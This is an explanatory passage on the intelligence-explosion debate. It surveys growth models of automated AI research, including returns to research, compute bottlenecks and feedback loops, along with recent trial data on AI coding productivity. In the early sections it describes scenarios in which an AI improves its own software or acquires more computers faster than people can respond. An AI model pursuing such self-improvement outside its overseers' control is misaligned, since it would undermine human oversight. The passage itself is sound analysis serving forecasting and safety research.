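Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected self-improving AI to advance very fast, but he agreed with Hanson that Engelbart could not have advanced that fast. He explained that "A computer mouse isn't recursive enough." He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

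Yudkowsky compared ordinary tools with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If programmers apply the compiler to its own code, it may run 50% faster. The faster compiler makes the same changes as before, only sooner, so applying it again gives no further speedup. He argued on Overcoming Bias that word processors are similar. Suppose Engelbart thought that struggling with the typewriter took ten times as much of a writer's effort as it really did. An expected gain of 20% would then turn out to be 2%, because the hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences. This argument applies Brooks's distinction between accidental and essential work to invention, since better tools for expressing ideas reduce only the accidental work.

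Hanson found such numbers implausible. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than a 1950s worker without them, and added, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the productivity gains that people can reinvest in making better tools, and that office work was mostly irrelevant to those.

Chip design is a harder case for Yudkowsky. A reader of his essay pointed out that nobody could lay out the next processor, with its two billion transistors, without using the current one. This gain can be reinvested, because engineers use computers to design the computers that will run the next design programs. But it mostly let the industry handle larger designs and stay on its existing trend. Yudkowsky's distinction is right, but his 2% is much too low for tools like these, and a large reinvestable gain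 does not by itself cause a spike.

He also argued that a small group gains little from improving its own productivity, because it gets most of its technology from other people. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% gain in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Even a group that did everything itself would gain little if each improvement led to a much smaller one. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a 50% boost leads to a further 10% and then 1%. Together these make the group 67% more productive, and the process is then nearly over. He thought an AI could escape both limits if it did nearly all the work of improving itself, including the work that engineers in the rest of the world would otherwise do.

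### Hall on automatic programming

The researcher J. Storrs Hall doubted that software improvement would be so easy for an AI. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he argued that if automatic programming were easy, ordinary programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. He said that advances in programming soon become tools anyone can use, and that those tools were improving steadily with "no huge explosion." Like Brooks, he thought the hard part of programming was deciding how a large system should work.

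Hall's observation is good evidence about what was easy in 2009. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable AI could do, because an assistant might be nearly useless until it understands a whole program and then become very useful. We therefore can't tell from a slow start whether progress will stay slow.

He also made an economic argument against isolated self-improvement. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on the sciences behind AI, so one AI as capable as one person would add almost nothing to their progress. He argued that it would do better to earn a salary as an accountant and buy new hardware every year. An AI good at designing chips should sell its designs and buy software from others. By the time it could match Intel on its own, Intel would have improved as well.

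Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers handed their jobs to AIs of equal ability and spent their salaries on computers to run them. With hardware and software both improving at about the rate of Moore's law, he calculated that the AIs would be doing the work of 5 billion people after ten years. He considered this an upper limit. The work done would double about every seven months, which is very fast, but it would grow by only about 7% in Clemmensen's three weeks. Estimates of the speed thus differed widely even among people who expected machines to take over research. Yudkowsky reported that Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy double in between a month and a year.

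### How long each round takes

Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem in terms of a single number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a nuclear reaction, k is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For self-improvement, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The report describes three cases.

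- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each improvement takes much more effort than the last, so research soon brings almost no further gain, even with very capable AI.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually adds to the work of billions of people and growth speeds up across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k well above 1).** An AI improves its own software or obtains more computers, and uses the gains to improve itself again before anyone has to build a chip factory.

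The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows that the speed of growth depends on delay as well as k. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because some of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not keep going without them. With the same k but no delay, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

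The same applies to Clemmensen's steps. Suppose each round of improvement raises capability by 10%. Capability then doubles after a little more than seven rounds. If a round involves rewriting and testing a program and takes a day, doubling takes about a week. If a round involves designing a chip and waiting for the factory to make it, and takes six months, doubling takes more than three and a half years. A spike within weeks is therefore possible only if software alone can go through many rounds of improvement before useful changes run out. Nobody in the dispute had measured how many rounds were possible.

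Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be high came mainly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so he inferred that better brains had not become vastly harder to find. He called this account "incredibly oversimplified." It is also weak evidence about engineers, who work on different machines and by different methods than evolution did. His comparison with human history is more persuasive. People invented farming, science and computers without ever being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI might be able to make equivalent changes to itself, so past growth may be a poor guide to its limits. This makes k uncertain but does not give a reason to think it is well above 1.

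### What would have changed their minds

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down how much improvement it expected from a given investment in research, and which historical observations would prove its view wrong. Most participants had never done this, but their arguments imply some tests.

If Clemmensen was right, companies that build their own tools should have needed less and less time to develop each new generation of products as the tools improved. Chip companies did not show this pattern. Their designers became much more productive in the 1990s, but the gains went mostly into bigger designs, and the industry expected design times to shorten only slightly. Clemmensen could reply that people still made too many of the decisions. Even then, he should give up the idea of a spike if computers came to make most of those decisions and new generations still arrived no faster.

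To change his mind, Hanson would have had to see a small group with private tools pull far ahead of its industry while buying little from outside. If the number of researchers had grown greatly and the pace of progress had then increased to match, that would also have undermined his hiring argument, but not his case against a lone winner.

Yudkowsky had made a bolder prediction in December 2008. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other things should either stall or take off when applied to itself, and steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. If AI did nearly all the work of improving AI for several years and progress continued at its old speed, that would contradict his prediction. The same progress would not count against it if people still did half the work, because they could be slowing down the rest.

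Hall's test was the easiest to apply, since a tool that made programmers drastically more productive would be on sale and people could measure its effect. Such a tool would refute his claim that automatic programming is hard, but not his argument about trade, because a company's competitors could buy it too.

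## How a productivity gain becomes faster progress: the models

Clemmensen and Hanson disagreed about how much one improvement helps with the next, and neither had a way to calculate it. Economists had an equation for a similar problem. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy, and researchers have since applied it to software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting it to data. It can be written as

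g = k × L^a × S^(−b)

S is software efficiency, or how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing. If a chess program needs half as much processor time as before to play equally well, S has doubled. The growth rate g, or pace of progress, is the proportion by which S rises each year. L is effective research labor, the number of researchers times what each gets done, so it rises when a laboratory hires or its tools improve. The constant k only sets the units and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's k.

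The argument depends on the exponents. The first, a, measures how much the pace rises with added labor. If a is 1, doubling labor doubles the pace. If a is 0.7, doubling labor raises the pace only 1.6-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another, as Brooks's programmers did. The second, b, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, every doubling of S halves the pace unless L rises to compensate.

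Low productivity enters the model through L. The coding tool in the earlier Amdahl's law example made the whole job 1.37 times as fast. If a is 0.7, that speedup raises the pace of progress by 25%.

### A one-off gain

Suppose a breakthrough makes every researcher m times as productive and nothing else changes. The pace jumps to m^a times its old value. Then, as S rises, the remaining ideas get harder and the pace falls. It returns to its old value once S has risen by a factor of m^(a/b).

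For example, let S start at 1 and grow at 25% a year, with a = 0.7, b = 1 and a fixed number of researchers. A tenfold gain in productivity raises the pace fivefold, to 125% a year. When b is 1 and labor is constant, S rises by the same absolute amount every year, so it now gains 1.25 a year instead of 0.25. After 3.2 years S has reached 5, against 1.8 without the breakthrough, and the pace is back to 25% and still falling. After 20 years the two figures are 26 and 6. The ratio between them approaches five, so the gain in the level of S is large and permanent, but the pace of growth keeps falling.

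In practice the number of researchers usually grows. For the pace to hold steady, L^a has to rise as fast as S^b, so S doubles a/b times whenever L doubles. The ratio a/b is r, the returns to research. If L grows by n a year, the pace settles at r × n, and a one-off gain in researchers' productivity lifts it above that rate only for a while. A permanent increase in the pace requires their productivity to keep growing at a higher rate.

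Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This corresponds to a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

The figures suggest that feedback could have overcome such a decline. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold decline takes about 41 years. If density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times in that period, while research effort doubled 4.2 times. That puts r at about 5. Ideas getting harder to find means that b is above zero, but r can still be well above 1. An r of 5 is too high for judging labor alone. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Bloom's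 team measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. On this account, Moore's law did not accelerate because the research workforce did not keep pace with the technology, growing 18-fold while density grew about a millionfold.

### Feedback

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its AI, it can run twice as many copies on the same computers, so L rises in proportion to S. Replacing L with S in the equation makes the pace of progress proportional to S^(a − b). If a is larger than b, so that r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research more than the extra difficulty of the next one slows it, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

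With b = 1 and a = 1.2, each doubling of S multiplies the pace by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. With a = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before. The table shows how these small differences compound if the first doubling takes a year.

| a (with b = 1) | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
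| 1.2 | 3.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |

In the top row, the total never exceeds 7.7 years, however many doublings are added. In the equation, S therefore reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects that to happen literally, since software must have some limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the result also depends on a hidden assumption that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and proves that S cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if the generation time does not shrink toward zero.

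This is a stricter form of Yudkowsky's point about delayed neutrons, and it matters well before progress would become infinite. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. In the top row of the table, the time for one doubling falls to three months after ten doublings. To keep accelerating after that, the laboratory would have to achieve more than one doubling per training run, shorten the runs, or improve models without retraining them.

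The value of r is also a poor guide to how quickly progress accelerates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, uses a median r of 1.2, the same ratio as in the table's top row. But its exponents are 0.3 and 0.25, where the table has 1.2 and 1, so each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. With these exponents, the doubling time halves after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement in software, compared with five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in the table.

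### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research labor over the same years. Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using the years 2013 to 2024, and found r to be somewhat below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared staff growth at AI companies with estimates of training efficiency and the fall in the computing needed to run AI models at a fixed level of performance.

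| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they allow both acceleration and decline. The range for language models excludes 1, but it rests on no better evidence than the others. Ho and Whitfill admit that counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of today's language models but owe much to work on computer vision.

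Deciding whose work to count is a general problem. For a chess program, one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. A narrow group in a new field grows faster because it starts small, and faster growth in labor lowers the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues hoped to use the data to choose between such measures, but they found that often no measure of research input fitted the data significantly better than assuming that research input had no effect. This is a serious weakness, because if the data can't show that labor matters, they can hardly show whether r is 0.8 or 1.3.

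The estimates may also be too high for a world with a fixed stock of computers. They come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some inventions help much only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore be due to the hardware. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Counting them would raise r.

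Forethought tried to correct for such things one at a time. It started with an r of 1.4 from computer vision, doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements after initial training. It then lowered r to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits. Every step is a judgment, and most of them change r by more than the 0.2 that separates the final figure from 1.

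### How much of the speed comes from feedback

Forethought then simulated what would happen once AI could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor would jump 900-fold, a one-off gain that would come before any feedback. In one of Forethought's calculations, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold because they duplicate some of each other's work, while making each one 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15-fold. Hanson's argument about hiring concerned extra people, so it applies less to extra speed. Forethought combined this calculation with interviews and other estimates and settled on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8.

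Its main result is a roughly 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Software accounts for about half of recent AI progress in the simulation, so three years of progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement, or a sixfold speed-up sustained for a year. The last column, calculated from Forethought's range for the initial jump, shows how often that jump would be enough by itself if the pace then stayed constant.

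| Progress achieved | Time taken | Forethought's simulations | Initial jump alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, feedback makes almost no difference to the odds, because the runs in which progress speeds up roughly cancel out those in which it slows down. Feedback does matter for the most sudden outcomes, which are closest to Clemmensen's spike. The headline figure is therefore mostly a forecast of a very large productivity gain, and someone who thinks r is below 1 could still accept the figure.

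Chan and colleagues calculated the opposite case, with feedback and no initial jump. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

But an a of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if they never got in one another's way. In the usual reading of the equation, a cannot exceed 1. If r stays the same but a is 0.6, the value Forethought uses for duplication among researchers, the same acceleration takes about three years. It also requires a millionfold improvement in software, compared with about 360-fold under Chan and colleagues' figures. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits, so a millionfold improvement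 might be the most that is possible.

### When computing power is the limit

So far the only input to research has been labor. But AI researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas, and a laboratory with a million tireless AI researchers might have to make them queue for it. To allow for this, replace L in the growth equation with a research input R that combines labor L and compute C:

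R = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both L and C start at 1, and the halves give them equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is high, researchers can make up for scarce compute, perhaps by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is low, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. Ten times the labor with the same compute gives R = 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8, and unlimited labor gives 1 / 0.5, or 2. This is exactly Amdahl's formula for a job of which labor makes up half. The ceiling rises with the elasticity, and from 1 upward there is none. (At exactly 1 the formula turns into the square root of L × C.)

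| σ | R with 10 times the labor | R with 1,000 times the labor | R with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

Even a low ceiling can still allow a large effect. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that software progress in the row for 0.83 would be about 30 times as fast as today's. But with any ceiling, progress slows once R stops rising, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Feedback then produces only a one-off gain, even if r is 3.

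*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the exact conditions for acceleration. If σ is above 1, the old rule holds, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labor's weight, which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

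Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory responds to a 1% change in relative prices by changing its ratio of compute to researchers by more than 1%, σ is above 1 and the laboratory is treating the two as substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where compute is no obstacle.

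They then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

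The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. More seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the version that depends most on that number.

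If that assumption were true, it would count against an elasticity of zero. With an elasticity of zero, research input would have stayed at the same level for a decade, and progress in algorithms should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical pace of algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. If the assumption holds, then either researchers can partly substitute for experiments, or they have learned to get more out of each one.

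Ho and Whitfill chose a middle value for σ, 1. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of companies' research spending. That leaves one-third for labor, so r has to exceed 3 for acceleration. Equivalently, every estimate of r is cut to a third, which lowers even their figure for language models to 0.63. Forethought cut r only from 4 to 3 at this step, because it thought that near-frontier experiments had not become more numerous in the past either. If it had cut r to a third instead, its final figure would have been about 0.5, so the treatment of experiments can decide whether r is high enough for acceleration.

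### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

In Whitfill and Wu's model, x is how many times smaller than the largest models an experiment can be and still be informative. If a trial at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed x doesn't change the conditions for acceleration, because the laboratory gets the benefit once and the number of experiments is then limited again. An x that kept rising because AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones would help. If x rose as fast as S, experiments would multiply along with the researchers and the bottleneck would disappear.

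Researchers can already make some of these predictions by extrapolating from very small runs with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such methods, but they warn that small trials may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. The transformer's advantage, for example, would have looked minor in small runs. But a software-only acceleration holds compute fixed, so the largest runs would stop growing in raw size, and the gap between them and small trials would not widen as it has in the past.

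A different reply is that better software makes the experiments themselves cheaper. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites past efficiency gains to argue that training runs and experiments could get progressively faster. Whitfill and Wu answer that such gains make the largest models cheaper in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford does not change. Both can be right, because experiments get cheaper for a laboratory that is content to test models of a fixed ability, but not for one that must test every idea on something close to its newest model.

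Better choice of experiments is harder to measure. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers said that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. The slowdown would be larger in every row of the table above. With equal weights, cutting compute to a tenth lowers R by 54% at σ = 2.58 and by 82% at σ = 0.5. So these researchers think that compute matters less than labor, while companies' budgets suggest that it matters more. The interviews are about what one person would do with less compute, and people may overestimate how well they would choose experiments.

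Chan and colleagues reason that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, so more researchers should speed it up. The slowdown is plausible, but it does not imply an equally large speedup, because a company that is short of people can become short of computers instead as it grows. At σ = 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the labor makes research 5.5 times as slow, while having ten times the labor makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

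Direct tests would be more useful than any of these arguments. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest checking how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones. This second test needs as much compute as a leading company's training run, so few people outside those companies could do it.

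### Before AI does all the research

Unlike the feedback equation, Tadepalli's model does not assume that AI has replaced every researcher. It divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and lets AI improve in two ways: by becoming more efficient at the tasks it already does, and by becoming able to do more tasks. Greater efficiency alone is eventually not enough, because the tasks left to people hold up the rest, as in Amdahl's law. Taking on more tasks is not enough alone either, because the same stock of computers has to be spread over more work. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own r, and both have to be above 1.

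Tadepalli estimated that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the earlier table. For the range of tasks, he used data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimated that each doubling lets AI take on 60% of the research work still left to people, which gives returns of 3.45.

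The second figure's apparently comfortable margin depends on the assumption that work at an AI company is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks. Its range, from 0.60 to 8.22, also includes values at which the condition fails. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which should make the true odds lower. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it was in 80% of the draws, is more robust. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model combined.

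Most of the models describe an intelligence explosion as growth in the number of machines rather than in their ability. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", and Ho and Whitfill remark that endless copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve little. Treating greater ability as equivalent to more copies could make r too low if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, or too high if ability is harder to raise than efficiency.

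Cunningham and colleagues asked how close AI companies already were to a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue without more people or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past trends, they calculated that each extra point would have to raise research output by at least 15%. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, so meeting that threshold would have required a speed-up of about 9.4-fold. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up, or about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the shortfall over the whole period does not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

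Their model also allows for temporary spurts of progress. Suppose that running an AI system involves two processes whose costs add up, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may accelerate at first, but once the improved process costs almost nothing, improving it further saves little because the other process accounts for nearly all the expense. Some processes are also close to a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, so such spurts seem likely.

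### Which breakthroughs would last

A breakthrough in engineering productivity gives a temporary boost if people remain the main source of research labor and their tools improve only once. The same happens if AI takes over the research but r is below 1, or if a fixed supply of compute limits what extra labor can do. A temporary boost can still be large. In the earlier example, a tenfold productivity gain left software almost five times as good as it would otherwise have been, and the extra speed took about three years to disappear.

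Progress can stay faster only if something keeps growing. Productivity could keep rising faster than before, or companies could keep hiring more people and buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI systems bring in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop is slower than one that involves only software because it depends on factories and power stations, but it can remove the limit that compute places on software. Feedback with r at exactly 1 would also give a steady pace, though nothing in the model would keep r at 1.

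For progress to accelerate through software alone, AI has to do nearly all the research or take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Returns to research must also be above 1 after allowing for compute, and each round of improvement must be shorter or more productive than the last. Clemmensen's scenario needed all of this to happen while people still made some of the decisions. The estimates allow for acceleration, but they do not support his timetable of days or weeks. Even Chan and colleagues' generous exponents give a tenfold pace only after a year and a half.

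At first, a temporary boost and an acceleration would look alike, because both start with a jump in the pace. They differ in whether the doublings after the jump get shorter or longer. If each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, as in the example with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the change should be obvious after five. If each takes only 3% less, as with Forethought's median values, the doubling time would shorten by 16% over five doublings, and existing measurements of software efficiency are far too rough to detect that.

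## What AI has done to software productivity, 2022 to 2026

Programmers have had a serious candidate for Clemmensen's breakthrough since June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted coding assistant based on a large language model. Early Copilot suggested how to finish the code a programmer was typing. During 2025, many programmers moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write, run and correct code across a whole project. Some work alongside the programmer, while others work on a task independently and return a finished change. A result from 2023 therefore applies to a very different tool from the agents of late 2026.

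### Trials of the first assistants

In the best-known early trial, published in 2023, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT had 95 freelance programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. About half, chosen at random, could use Copilot, and they took 56% less time than the others, which made them more than twice as fast. But the server was a new program with clear requirements, so nearly all the work was coding. In terms of Amdahl's law, the trial estimated how much faster the improved part of the job became (m), but not how large that part is in an ordinary job (s).

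Cui and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary work. They combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with almost 5,000 developers in total. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot and counted pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. Developers with access completed 26% more. The estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

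The two results are consistent. If Copilot also made coding 2.3 times as fast at these companies, an overall gain of 26% implies that coding took up about 37% of developers' working time. The true share could be higher, because some developers with access to Copilot hardly used it.

### Slower in 2025, probably faster in 2026

Neither trial focused on experts working on large programs they already know well, which is the hardest case for an AI tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 such developers for METR, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own work, most an hour or two long, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with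 AI features, and Claude models.

Sixteen expert developers working on familiar projects took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The slowdown in this group is poor evidence about programmers in general. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's estimates of how much time they saved.

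METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first experiment, so they offer the fairest comparison with it. They took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The other 47, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but the change from the first experiment is large.

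METR thinks the true gain was probably bigger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

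A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those where the developer had predicted large savings. If the missing tasks were like this second group, including them would raise the average by only a few points. But developers held back the most extreme cases, and there are no results for tasks that never entered the experiment.

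METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, a researcher took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all produced in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. METR (2026) calculated that the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on these tasks, but called this a soft upper bound on their real gain, because people give agents jobs they would never have done by hand, such as making an attractive chart of minor data. Such a job can count as a tenfold time saving while adding almost no value.

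Technical workers also reported larger gains in speed than in value when METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work with AI, the median answers to three differently worded questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents gave answers of tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

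If the respondents misjudged their speed by the same proportion as the developers in the 2025 trial, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third, and a reported 1.4-fold gain would be a slight loss. Nobody knows whether developers make the same error with newer tools.

The latest experiment gives everyone the same job, so participants can't hold back tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants were randomly assigned one of two models and had eight hours to make a script for training a language model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the earlier Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is strong evidence that better models still make people faster, at least on a task with a score that both the person and the agent can check immediately. The pilot can't show how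 either group compares with people who have no AI, and few developers are now willing to take part without it.

### From code to finished software

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only single tasks, but Clemmensen's argument depends on finished tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, from the first line of code to the release. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

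*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all, using records from 718 companies that cover about 700,000 workers up to March 2026. The table's middle column gives the combined effect of autocomplete and both kinds of agent, and the last column gives the effect of agents alone.

| | Individual developers on GitHub | Whole companies |
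|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many | 30% more |
| Commits (sets of saved changes) | 180% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 150% more | 23% more |
| Finished work | 30% more releases | No significant increase in completed tasks or projects |

The companies' gains are smaller partly because their averages include employees who never used the tools. But both studies found that AI increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In the company data, the number of completed tasks rose by at most 12%, and the tasks did not seem to get bigger.

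Neither design is as reliable as a randomized trial. A developer may start using an agent because a big project is about to begin, and that project would have raised output anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI and looking for differences before adoption. These checks make a large error less likely. The effects also grew around the dates when companies launched major models.

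All these units vary in size, which is also the old problem with lines of code. Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that nothing a software team produces comes in a standard size, so no count of it measures speed objectively. If developers now put more into each release, counting releases misses some of the gain. Function points were supposed to solve this problem, but neither of these studies used them.

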